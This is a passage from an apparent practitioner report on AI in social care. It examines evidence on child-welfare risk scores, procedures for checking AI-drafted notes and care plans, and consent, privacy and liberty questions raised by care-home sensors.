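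The county had told staff little about the model, for fear that they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented anyway, for example by running the tool without a relative and then again with the relative included. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. This contrasts with the survey in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), in which every screener felt adequately prepared to use the tool and most understood how the score worked. Staff can know how to run a tool without knowing what goes into it, which may explain some of the difference. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common the confusion was, but they show that a council should not rely on staff saying they feel prepared.

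### Race, with and without the screeners' discretion

Black children make up a much larger share of referrals in Allegheny County than of its population, so a central question is whether the score widens or narrows that gap. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares staff decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone. The table gives the share of children whose referrals the county investigated, or would have investigated.

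| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

When staff made the decisions, the gap was less than half what it would have been using the score alone. Staff may have achieved this without thinking about race. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), an account by one of the researchers, describes a worker dismissing a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to what is happening today. But under the hypothetical score-only rule, 58% of all children would have been investigated, more than staff chose to investigate, and a stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap. The county has also never proposed letting the score decide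 alone.

Accuracy figures can be unreliable, as the same study shows. The researchers first reported that the score alone was more accurate than staff who used it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. After the county sent them better data, the order reversed, to 48.4% for the score and 50.4% for staff. They no longer think the data support a clear conclusion either way.

Rittenhouse and colleagues examined whether staff treated Black and white families more alike once they had the score. They analysed 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral if it involved a Black child. This gap fell by about three points afterwards. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or roughly half. Most of the change came from high-scoring referrals, where the default applies.

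One study thus credits staff with restraining the tool, and the other credits the tool with restraining staff. Both can be right, because staff could do better than the score alone and better still when they have the score to consult. However, the studies disagree about how much the tool changed the gap. In the table, the gap barely moved after the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that the tool did not significantly change it. Rittenhouse and colleagues covered more years and counted referrals, whereas the other studies counted individual children, which may explain the difference. Two of the three Rittenhouse researchers also helped to build the tool, and their before-and-after comparison cannot fully rule out the effects of other changes in the county. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that mistakes fell for both Black and white children, but they define a mistake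 by whether a removal followed, so this evidence has the same weakness as the score.

Concerns about such tools extend beyond race. A 2022 Associated Press review questioned their reliability, and the AI Incident Database's *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects* summarises an American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found higher risk scores for households with disabled residents.

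### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence on whether a score helps children comes from an experiment by Grimon and Mills in Larimer County. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which new referrals to investigate. One person read the allegation aloud, and another then looked up the family in the tool. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the tool showed a score for some families, chosen at random, but not for the others. The researchers followed 4,681 children through statewide hospital records.

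Children in the families with a displayed score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so this result on its own does not meet the usual 5% standard. An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small improvement that just meets it. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the way of combining them. The trial is encouraging, but another one should repeat it before a council counts on a benefit of this size.

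The score changed which children the teams chose to investigate, but staff did not get these results by obeying it. The teams investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% otherwise. Teams that had seen a score also mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events more often in their notes. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where staff expressed uncertainty in their notes.

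The most likely explanation is that a quick summary of the family's past freed the team to ask what had changed, which is the purpose of steps four and five of the order of work. The score may matter less than this suggests, because the researchers cannot rule out that any prompt to think about the family's history would have had the same effect. A council could test a plain reminder much more cheaply than a model.

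Grimon and Mills conclude that staff and score together did better than either would alone. The comparison with staff alone comes from the trial, but they had to simulate the comparison with the score alone because the law did not allow the score to decide. Even with assumptions that favoured the score, staff with the tool did slightly better, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Their model was also a fairly simple formula that did not include the new allegation, so the result is weak evidence of how a current AI system that could read the whole referral would compare with staff.

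The trial's results favour the Colorado arrangement, where a high score informs the decision but doesn't set a default. Without the tool, children who scored 20, the top score, and whom the team chose not to investigate went on to have far more hospital visits than average. With the tool, such children had close to the average number, so forcing an investigation for every top score would have added little. But in Allegheny the racial gap narrowed most where there was a default, so a county that removed its default might lose some of that gain.

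The Colorado trial included only 170 Black children, too few to show much about race. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant narrowing of health gaps between groups, but the researchers later found a mistake in that test, and the result is no longer significant. The 56% reduction in the Black–white gap in hospital admissions that Allegheny County Department of Human Services quotes from the 2022 version therefore deserves little weight.

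### New York and the objection about poverty

An Allegheny supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that people who use public services leave records, and that these records drive the score even if the child is in no danger. Critics make the same objection more forcefully about New York City, where the Administration for Children's Services has used predictive models since 2018. The agency now has six, according to the news and culture site Defector. The original model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child.

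Those variables include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood, how the family manages its money and whether a parent was abused as a child. They also include earlier contact with the agency, even if investigators found no abuse or neglect. Critics argue that these variables are proxies for poverty and race, and that one investigation helps to justify the next. Richard Wexler, who runs a campaign group for child protection reform, argues that the predictions are self-fulfilling. If an agency mistakes a family's poverty for neglect, and the family is still poor a year later, the agency will probably repeat the mistake and the model will appear to have been right. In 2024, 82% of the agency's investigations concerned Black or Latino families, who make up 48% of the city's population.

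The agency replies that it uses its models only to choose which cases staff should review first, not to make final decisions, and that they could help it use its resources better. It handles more than 65,000 calls a year. Its own audit found substantial differences between racial and ethnic groups in the original model, which it attributes partly to real differences between the groups and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases". The agency sees no need for public oversight of the models.

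This reply has some merit. New York's original model predicts severe harm, which is closer than removal to what a manager wants to know, and an extra review by experienced staff could clear a family as well as incriminate it. Leaving out every sign of poverty might also make a model worse at finding children in danger, since Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that poverty causes maltreatment and is not merely associated with it. But the agency's case against public oversight is weak. Choosing which cases get an extra review affects families even if a person makes the final decision, and parents can't challenge the use of a variable they don't know about.

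The harm from a high risk score depends largely on the response it triggers. A model that picks out poor families may be useful if it leads to help with rent or food, but not if it leads to an investigation of parents whose main problem is money. For a single referral, a manager can check whether the records that probably raised the score describe a danger to the child or a shortage of money.

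## Checking AI-written notes, assessments and care plans

More and more of the records that managers read alongside risk scores begin as AI drafts. One AI transcription tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article by an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the effects of AI on society. A mistake in a draft is easiest to correct on the day of the visit, while the social worker still remembers the conversation, since anyone who reads the draft later has only the text to go on.

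### How a conversation becomes a record

Suppose Ray, a 79-year-old widower, has fallen in his kitchen, and a social worker visits to assess his needs. Her phone records the conversation. Software transcribes the recording, summarises the transcript and arranges the summary under the headings of the council's assessment form. A funding panel that has never met Ray then decides how much help he gets.

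| Stage | What can go wrong | In Ray's case |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Nobody says the important thing aloud, or the microphone misses it | He grips the worktop to stay upright |
| Transcript | Wrong word or wrong speaker | "I don't take the blue tablets" loses its "don't" |
| Summary | Omission, invention, inference or changed tone | "I'll not have strangers in the house at night" becomes "declines support" |
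| Assessment form | A heading changes the meaning of a remark | A joke about whisky appears under "substance use" |
| Later decisions | Readers treat the draft's wording as fact | The panel offers no visits because he "declines support" |

Katri Ylönen, who teaches social care in Finland, worries most about the first stage. In Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija tekoälystä sosiaalialalla*, Ylönen points out that if the record leaves out how ill or anxious a client looked, a colleague may not realise how serious the situation is. The worker could describe such signs aloud during the visit, but workers form many of their interpretations only afterwards, and few would want to say in front of Ray that his shirt is filthy.

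Notes that people write themselves also leave out a lot. Maxim Topaz, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, found that about half of the patients' problems discussed in US home healthcare visits never reached the record, according to TechTarget's *AI scribes may miss critical SDOH data* (SDOH stands for social determinants of health, such as housing and food). A fair check therefore compares an AI summary with the note that a busy worker would otherwise have written.

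Accuracy figures usually describe the transcript. Coram (2025), a children's charity, reports that a pilot of Magic Notes at Kingston Council in London achieved over 96% transcript accuracy, against a target of 85%. Like the word error rate, this figure counts Ray's "don't" the same as any other word, and it doesn't cover the summary.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* describes tools that produce documents already formatted for a public body's systems. This saves retyping, but a box marked "mental health" could lead the software to fill it in even if nobody raised the subject. Other software may later search the record. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a family's case but could not correctly identify which notes related to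 the family's goals, especially in complex cases. A tool like this searching Ray's record could overlook a correct note or repeat a wrong one.

### Transcription and inference

Ray tells his social worker, "There's not much point cooking for one." A transcript reproduces the sentence. A summary might read "Ray reports low mood", which is an inference, and the word "reports" wrongly implies that Ray said it himself. The social worker may conclude for herself that Ray is eating too little, because his fridge held only milk and an out-of-date pie and he has made two new holes in his belt.

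The recording can't settle whether Ray is depressed, so the social worker should treat the AI's inference as a question to ask him. If he says he has slept badly since his wife died, she can record that in his words and add her own conclusion and reasons. If she has no evidence for the inference, she should delete it. It may still have been useful, since she might not otherwise have thought to ask.

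Calling these products transcription tools makes the distinction easy to miss. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, compares Magic Notes to a Dictaphone with a built-in typewriter and says staff don't ask it to analyse anything. But he also says it produces a list of actions from a supervision meeting. To do that, the software has to classify some remarks as decisions, so a supervisor who said "we could ring the school" may read that she agreed to ring it.

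### What 39 interviews found

The fullest British study of these tools in use is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, published in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an English organisation that gives legal advice on adult social care. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools. The rest included managers who bought or evaluated them and experts from industry and universities.

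The social workers were mostly enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. One said they no longer worked at weekends or late at night, and another could see four times as many people a month, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Neurodivergent and disabled staff sometimes benefited most. One social worker used the time saved to message children and ask how school had gone, which was more contact than the law required.

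The same people described serious errors. One tool wrote that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned suicide. The social worker caught the error before it reached the council's system. Other drafts contained wrong names or "gibberish", or covered the weather and pets when the important subject was a child's distress at their parents' arguments. Several interviewees found the style too formal and academic, and one called the way a tool referred to children "horrific". One interviewee had seen wrong names and talk of somebody's cat on a child's file because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly.

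Some social workers read an AI draft for two minutes and pasted it into the case system, while others checked it line by line. Parker reports that some spent hours. A few checked so carefully that they saved no time. Nobody reported leaving AI errors in their own records, but people did see them in colleagues' records, so some social workers who feel sure of their own checking are probably wrong.

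These accounts don't give an error rate, so the invented suicidal thoughts could be a one-in-50 or a one-in-50,000 event. Councils' own evaluations don't give one either, because they mostly measured time saved. People who agree to discuss a tool may also like it more than their colleagues do. The interviews are at least a year old, and tools built on newer models may make fewer errors. Parker accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce records at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes.

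Suppliers reply that a professional reviews every draft. The researchers heard this throughout their interviews with industry, and CASCAIDr notes that the tools are designed so that a worker must sign off the text before it goes any further. This means the software doesn't write the record unsupervised, but safety then depends on a check that takes one person two minutes and another an hour. Abridge, which makes a similar tool for American hospitals, also monitors clinicians' edits, ratings and comments, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). This monitoring reveals only the errors that clinicians notice. Officials in Ontario, Canada, gave a weaker reply after the province's Auditor General found that approved tools had produced invented and incomplete medical notes. They said that doctors must review the notes and that there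 had been no reports of harm to patients, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. However, people don't report harm from errors they haven't noticed.

### A doll in a court report

In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker used ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot, to help write a report for the Children's Court, and neither the worker nor the manager who approved the report noticed a serious error in it. The report concerned a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. According to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later presented the same doll as a strength of the parents, who had provided "age-appropriate toys".

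The doll was real, but the software described it as a sign of good parenting when it was a sign of danger. A reviewer who only checked that the parents had given the child toys could have passed the sentence. The worker claimed to have checked and edited ChatGPT's text, and the team manager reviewed and signed off the report. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed unusual language and a poor risk assessment. The department withdrew and replaced the report, and the error did not change what happened to the child.

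The department then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use. These signs don't prove that staff used it, since people also write odd sentences themselves. But the department had given staff no specific training or rules on such tools, and almost 13% of its workforce had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The commissioner ordered the department to block ChatGPT, Copilot and similar tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026.

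The case is weak evidence about the accuracy of current tools. The worker used a general chatbot from 2023, and the commissioner's explanation that language models do not reason is a poor description of today's models. The way the error was found is more relevant, because the lawyer was suspicious partly due to the style, and newer models write more naturally. In Dumfries and Galloway, managers check that notes are personal and don't look as if AI wrote them. This may remove stock phrases, but a wrong note is harder to spot when it reads naturally. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI-generated care records to be clearly identifiable, so that later readers would at least know where to be careful.

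Courts may also ask how a report was written. Police forces in England and Wales have been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements. Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, suggests that a defence lawyer could ask what information the AI received, what it produced and what anyone changed. A council can answer these questions if it keeps the AI draft with the signed report.

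### When the recording outranks the worker

Checking a draft against a recording can give the recording too much weight. In the 2026 study *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave four social workers in South Korea an AI note-taking tool, Care Fish, for two weeks of home visits to older people. The tool picked up information that the workers had missed. The workers found and corrected its errors while re-entering the text into their existing systems.

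But the workers began to treat the recording and the AI-generated citations as authoritative and to check their own observations against them. Both workers and clients also spoke differently because they expected the tool to record them. A two-week study of four people can't show how common these effects are, but they are plausible, and they matter for someone like Ray. If he says he is managing fine while gripping the worktop, the recording supports only what he said. The social worker should not remove her note about his grip just because she can't find it in the audio.

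The re-entry step may have helped the workers find errors because it made them handle the text piece by piece. Pasting a whole draft into the case system takes a few seconds and doesn't require anyone to read it.

### A checking procedure

The steps below suit any AI draft that could affect someone's safety, rights or support. Notes of an internal team meeting need much less checking. Some councils ban AI transcription for statutory assessments, mental capacity decisions and safeguarding, while others allow it if the person consents and the worker reviews the result.

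1. Before opening the draft, write down the key facts from memory, including what you saw. For Ray, these might be two falls, the tablets he has stopped taking, the grip on the worktop, the empty fridge and his wish to stay in the house.
2. Check every statement about risk, and every name, date, negative and quotation, against the recording.
3. Compare your list with the draft and add what is missing.
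4. Mark each inference. Ask the person about it, adopt it as your own conclusion with reasons, or delete it.
5. Let the person correct the record.
6. Sign it, with the date and a line on what you checked.

The worker has to make the list before reading the draft, because a fluent draft can replace her memory of the visit. Once she has read that Ray "had a fall", she may not remember that he mentioned two. Making the list in the car outside takes five minutes.

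Searching the transcript for "not" and "never" is quick but finds only the negatives the software kept. If the transcript has lost Ray's "don't", the worker will find out only by listening to the passage about his tablets. Before the system deletes the audio, she should therefore listen to whatever he said about medicines, harm, money and refusing help, even if the transcript looks fine. Topaz says most systems in American healthcare discard the audio and transcript soon after producing the note.

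Some social workers dictate their notes into the tool while travelling to their next visit instead of recording the conversation. The recording then contains the worker's account of what Ray said, so only Ray can confirm his words.

Ray may spot errors that the worker can't, such as the wrong daughter's name. But like any reader, he is likely to miss an omission, so "What have I left out?" is a better question for the worker to ask him than "Is this right?" He can correct the facts and his own words. If he disagrees with the worker's professional conclusion, he can't remove it, but she should record his disagreement next to it. In child protection, she should hold back any passage that could put a child at risk if a parent read it.

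A signature should mean that the worker could defend every sentence without mentioning the software. She may need to, since an error she missed could have professional or legal consequences for her. The procedure won't catch everything. Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias, like the one Rickman measured, is harder for a social worker to spot than a false statement.

### Testing a care plan line by line

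A care plan may be accurate and still not suit the person, so the social worker, or the care worker who knows the person best, should check each line against the person's wishes and routine. Here are four lines from an invented draft for Ray.

| AI draft | What Ray said | Corrected line |
|---|---|---|
| "Assist with washing and dressing at 7.30am." | He washes himself but can't reach his feet. He listens to the radio in bed until nine. | "Visit after 9. Ray washes himself. Help with his feet, socks and shoes." |
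| "Prepare a nutritious lunch daily." | He cooked for his wife for years. Since the fall he has been afraid to lift pans. | "Ray cooks. Lift and drain the pans for him." |
| "Encourage attendance at the day centre to reduce isolation." | He went there with his wife and won't go back. He misses his allotment. | "No day centre. His neighbour drives him to the allotment on Thursdays at ten." |
| "Wear falls pendant at all times." | He will wear it by day but not in bed. | "Wears the pendant by day. Takes it off at night and knows he might lie on the floor until the morning visit." |

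The worker can test a line by asking whether it would suit the man next door equally well. "Prepare a nutritious lunch daily" would, which suggests that it is based more on a template than on Ray's needs. It would also have stopped Ray from cooking, one of the few things he could still enjoy. Some lines should be standard, such as the dose of a medicine, and the worker should check those against the prescription.

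The line about the pendant records a risk that Ray has chosen to take. If there is real doubt about his mental capacity to make that choice, someone has to assess his capacity before the plan relies on his answer. If a person can't express their wishes in words, the reviewer can ask relatives and regular care workers about them, and watch how the person responds to the routine.

If the care agency has nobody free after nine, the plan should record that Ray wants a later visit and that the agency can't yet provide one. If the worker changes his recorded preference to fit the rota, the next reviewer will think he likes getting up at half past seven.

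### What an hour of checking costs

Government ministers promote these tools largely because they save time, and their main example is a pilot of Magic Notes in adult social care in Swindon, England. Between April and July 2024, 19 social workers and a leadership support officer used the tool in 184 meetings. The average time to write up a Care Act assessment fell from four hours to 90 minutes, according to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024).

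That saves two and a half hours per assessment, or 63% of the original time. If a social worker spent an extra hour on the checks above, she would still save an hour and a half, or 38%. But if her service had already given her more cases based on the 63% saving, she would not have that hour for checking. Parker argues that services should reserve some of the saved time for reviewing drafts.

This is only an illustration, because the council did not specify how much checking its 90 minutes already included. Social workers who were already checking thoroughly may need little extra time, but an hour may not be enough for those who were skimming. The council reported these figures itself, without a comparison group, in an announcement that also covered a new contract with the supplier. Savings elsewhere have varied. Kingston's staff completed notes and assessments 50–60% faster, while HealthDay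 reported that, in a study of five American hospitals, the doctors who used AI note-taking the most saved a little over half an hour a day.

### A shorter conversation

Swindon's assessment conversations also got shorter, from an hour and a half to 35 minutes on average. The Department of Health and Social Care repeated the pilot's results in November 2026, but gave the new length as 30 minutes. By either figure, the conversations are more than 60% shorter, and the government presents this as a success.

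Losing some of this time probably did no harm. A social worker who isn't typing can look at the person and doesn't have to stop them mid-sentence to catch up. A shorter visit is also less tiring for someone who is frail, and lets the next person on the waiting list be seen sooner. But note-taking may not explain the whole difference. Morgan told CELCIS that some staff in Dumfries and Galloway said note-taking used to take up 30–40% of some complex meetings. Removing that much from a 90-minute conversation would leave 54–63 minutes. The comparison is rough because the meetings were of a different kind, but it suggests that 20 minutes or more of actual conversation may have been lost in Swindon.

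Those minutes could have been small talk or repeated questions that the tool made unnecessary, or the time when a man like Ray, after insisting for half an hour that he was fine, admitted that he had stopped going upstairs. Topaz observes that people often mention social needs quietly or indirectly, and someone with dementia or a speech impairment needs longer to mention anything. Swindon could find out by comparing short and long assessments of similar people, counting the needs found in each and how many people came back within a few months with a need that the first assessment had missed.

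## Managing ethical risk: consent, privacy, unfairness and alarms

Some harms come from the way a service uses an AI tool, even when the tool's output is accurate. A social worker can correct every sentence of an AI-written assessment and still not know that the visit was too short for the person to admit what was wrong. A bedroom sensor could detect every fall and still make a woman feel watched, or give her care home a reason to stop sending someone to sit with her when she wakes at night. Managing ethical risk is the routine work of finding such harms in advance, reducing them, and deciding what would make the service stop using the tool.

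A manager can do this in about an hour with a care worker and, ideally, the resident or a relative:

1. Name the people the tool could harm, and how. "Privacy" is too vague to act on, but "night staff will hear Joan talking to her late husband" is not.
2. Judge how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Plain words work better than a score. Many risk forms multiply likelihood by severity, each from 1 to 5, so a rare death (1 × 5) scores the same as a constant nuisance (5 × 1).
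3. Choose a safeguard, after asking whether the service could meet the need without the tool.
4. Name an owner, who must have the authority to switch the tool off.
5. Write down the sign that means stop.
6. Set a review date, and review sooner after an injury, a complaint, a software update or a change in the person's health.

In England, the Care Quality Commission already expects care providers to manage risks and monitor what AI produces, but a provider could do both without deciding when it would stop using a tool. It is best to decide this before introducing the tool, as Kishimoto and Kudo recommended in Japan.

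### What the two standard assessments can miss

Councils usually write two other documents before they introduce an AI tool. Data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment describes the data, why it will be used, whether the use is necessary and proportionate, and how to reduce the risks. Public bodies use an equality impact assessment to check whether a plan would disadvantage people because of a characteristic such as age, disability or race, and to show that they have met their duty under the Equality Act 2010.

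For a bedroom sensor, the data protection assessment would cover who can replay the sound and how long the supplier keeps it. A very secure sensor could pass even if it missed half of all falls. The equality assessment would cover whether the sensor works less well for people who can't call out. If a home planned to end night checks for everybody, the plan could pass this assessment because no group of residents would lose more than another.

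A thorough author could cover more, since risk in data protection law includes physical harm. But both documents normally describe a whole project, and neither includes instructions for a night worker when a resident keeps covering the sensor with a towel. Ireland is moving towards a broader assessment. From 2027 it will expect care services to assess monitoring technology for purpose, impact, human rights, privacy and safety, and to disclose which bedrooms and bathrooms have cameras, according to Highland Radio's *Care homes to declare where and why CCTV is being used* (2026).

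### The Oxford definition on a night shift

People have to agree on what care should protect before they can identify harm. In April 2025, a collaboration based at the University of Oxford proposed a set of values for adult social care in a white paper from the Institute for Ethics in AI. *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* defines responsible use as meaning that AI "supports and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach fundamental values of care". These values are human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing.

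More than 70 people and organisations took part, including people who receive care, unpaid carers, care workers, care providers and technology companies. They chose to start from the purpose of care rather than from problems AI might solve, such as staff shortages. They don't define a tool as responsible just because it saves workers time.

The word "unfairly" leaves room for justified intrusions, such as a sensor that reduces a resident's privacy but prevents a broken hip. But the definition includes no method for choosing when two values conflict, and it covers privacy only as one of the human rights. The Department of Health and Social Care's September guidance refers providers to the project. The Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) added an update in October 2026 welcoming the inclusion of the project's work in official guidance.

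Many of the care workers the collaboration interviewed had not started using generative AI, mainly because they were unsure what their employers allowed. Others used it to write notes in English, their second language, or to look up a resident's symptoms. Frontline workers from England, Wales and Scotland met in Oxford in May 2024 and wrote their own statement, the Careworkers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024).

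The collaboration's guidance consists of "I" and "we" statements that people can compare with their own experience of care. The table presents the same six values as questions to ask during a shift.

| Value | Question for the care worker | A reason to tell the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Who can see or hear her through this device? | It stays on while staff wash her |
| Independence | Does she do less for herself since it arrived? | Staff steer her back to bed at every alert, although she can walk to the toilet |
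| Choice and control | How would she tell us to turn it off? | She covers it every evening and staff uncover it |
| Dignity | Would I say this about her to her face? | An AI-written note calls her "non-compliant" |
| Equality | Who does it work badly for? | A man whose face barely moves because of Parkinson's disease always gets a low pain score |
| Wellbeing | Is she sleeping, eating and talking better? | She falls less, but nobody has sat with her at night for a week |

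### Ten issues from the summer of 2026

Services that try to apply such values face questions they can't settle alone. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) collects these questions for the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), with funding from the Department of Health and Social Care. The briefing draws on discussions with four technology suppliers and two sector organisations, and on a "practice surgery" that 54 people from local authorities and adult social care attended on 5 August.

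Three of its ten issues directly concern the person receiving care: consent and lawful basis, the law on mental capacity and deprivation of liberty, and surveillance by sensors. Three concern the worker: AI inference that people mistake for transcription, the unclear meaning of human oversight in a busy team, and loss of skills. The other four concern organisations: governance lags behind adoption, managers treat adopting AI as a purchase rather than a change of culture, evidence is weak on anything except time saved, and councils lack good ways to share problems.

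Lacey states that the briefing is not a formal research study or evaluation. It doesn't measure how common each problem is, and people who receive care were not among the groups consulted. Four of the six separate discussions were with suppliers, who have products to sell. Still, the briefing is good evidence that councils were puzzled by the law, because people rarely gain anything by admitting in front of colleagues that they don't know it. The national guidance followed in November, but it has no statutory force, so it cannot settle a disputed point of law.

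### Consent to what?

Consent was the most prominent theme in the briefing. It is difficult partly because the word covers several legal questions with different answers.

Data protection law requires an organisation to have a lawful basis for using personal data, and consent is only one option. For AI note-taking in someone's own care, the NHS's *Guidance for IG professionals* (information governance) advises that the most likely bases are a public task and the provision of health and care. Staff don't need explicit consent, but they must be open about using the tool. A private care home may need another basis, such as its legitimate interests. Relying on consent would often be a mistake because consent must be freely given, and a resident who depends on the home for every meal may not feel free to refuse.

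Some councils ask for agreement anyway. Cheshire West and Chester's version of *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care*, a chapter in its staff manual, tells staff to take notes by hand if someone refuses Magic Notes, and to stop recording at once if the person changes their mind. But staff may normally still use what they have already recorded. A man who says "turn that off" just after mentioning his debts would probably expect the council to delete what he said about them, so staff should explain this rule before they start recording.

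The next question is whether the person has the mental capacity to decide about the tool. *When AI Becomes A Friend* (Bolwig, 2026), an article on companion chatbots, points out that English law has no ready-made test of capacity to use AI. An assessor has to identify the information relevant to the particular person and decision. A resident deciding about a bedroom sensor needs to understand roughly that a device will pick up her noises or movements, that staff will come when it does, that they may look in less at other times, and that she can say no. She doesn't need to know how the software classifies sounds.

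If a person can't understand what they are being asked to consent to, even with help, whoever decides in their best interests must consider their past and present wishes and any less restrictive option. A daughter, for example, can say what her mother would have wanted, but can't consent for her without legal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare.

Participants in the SCIE discussions also asked whether staff should use AI transcription in capacity assessments at all. A transcript could help by showing what the assessor asked and how the person replied. A summary is riskier because it may turn a hesitant, contradictory answer into a clear one, when the hesitation is part of what the assessor has to judge.

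### Monitoring and the new test for deprivation of liberty

In a care home, monitoring can also contribute to a deprivation of liberty, for which Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires legal safeguards. For 12 years, UK courts used the "acid test" from the Cheshire West case. Someone who lacked capacity to decide where to live counted as deprived of liberty if staff continuously supervised and controlled her and she was not free to leave. In such cases, care homes in England had to apply for authorisation under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards.

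Seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled that test on 2 June 2026 in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Care homes must now consider the person's whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, how normal the setting is, and whether the person objects. Someone without mental capacity can also give "valid consent" to their confinement if they have a basic awareness of how they live and can show whether they are happy with it. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. The government confirmed in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) that the change applied immediately across the UK.

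Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. They have reason to worry, because residents who now fall outside Article 5 lose its safeguards, and staff may mistake resignation for contentment. But the new test may change less than the charities fear. *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026), a review by the law firm Weightmans, describes a July case about a young woman with a learning disability in supported living. She had told different people different things about where she wanted to live, so the judge did not infer consent. The doors were locked and she could go out only with support, and the judge found that she was clearly deprived of her liberty.

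Mondaq's *DoLS Changes 2026* advises care homes that compliance alone is not consent, and that they should apply for authorisation if in doubt. It adds that valid consent to living in a home does not cover care and treatment. By the same reasoning, seeming content in the home does not mean a resident has agreed to a sensor in her bedroom.

In a passage reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026), the judges listed electronic monitoring with sedatives and physical restraints as things that carers can overuse or misuse. The effect on someone's liberty depends largely on what staff do after an alert. Helping a woman to the toilet doesn't confine her, but leading her back to bed each time she gets up might. Staff shouldn't treat quiet nights in the sensor's log as proof that she is content. Repeated trips to a locked door may be evidence that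 she objects, and Derbyshire County Council tells providers in *Deprivation of liberty* that an objection points towards a deprivation of liberty.

### A sensor in Joan's bedroom

Suppose Joan is 88, lives in an English care home, and has advanced dementia and arthritis in her left hip. She speaks only a few words and has fallen twice this month on her way to the toilet at night. The home is considering a wall sensor and a pain-assessment app. The manager demonstrates the sensor to Joan on two days, but she can't understand what it is for. The manager concludes that Joan lacks capacity to make this decision and meets Joan's daughter, the care worker who knows Joan best, and a nurse.

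The group first needs some idea of how much a sensor would help. In a trial in Dorset, England, six care homes fitted bedroom walls with sensors that tracked sound, movement and breathing and sent alerts to staff phones. In five of the homes, falls dropped by 49.2%, ambulance call-outs by 63.7% and transfers to hospital by 79.3%, according to council figures reported by *Al-Ittihad*, an Abu Dhabi newspaper that followed up a BBC report. A council official said residents slept better because staff made fewer routine checks.

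A sensor could plausibly cause these large improvements by bringing a worker to the bedside before someone stands up. But the figures, as reported, have no comparison group and leave out one home, which might have done worse. Homes also tend to try a new device after a bad spell, when falls would probably have decreased anyway. The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance links to a case study reporting that a different device cut falls by 84% in a single home. A drop from 25 falls to four would produce that figure, and it might have happened because a few residents who often fell died or moved. In *Clear the fog*, the Nuffield Trust, a British health research organisation, calls for more data on how well AI tools work in social care. None of the Dorset figures measured whether residents minded the sensors.

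The group then compares the options from the least to the most intrusive.

| Option | What it could do for Joan | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| A trip to the toilet at eleven, a night light, a lower bed | Remove some of the reasons she falls | Very little |
| A movement sensor beside the bed | Alert staff when she gets up | Staff know when she leaves her bed |
| An acoustic sensor | Also detect a cry, a thud or choking | It can pick up private speech and visitors' voices |
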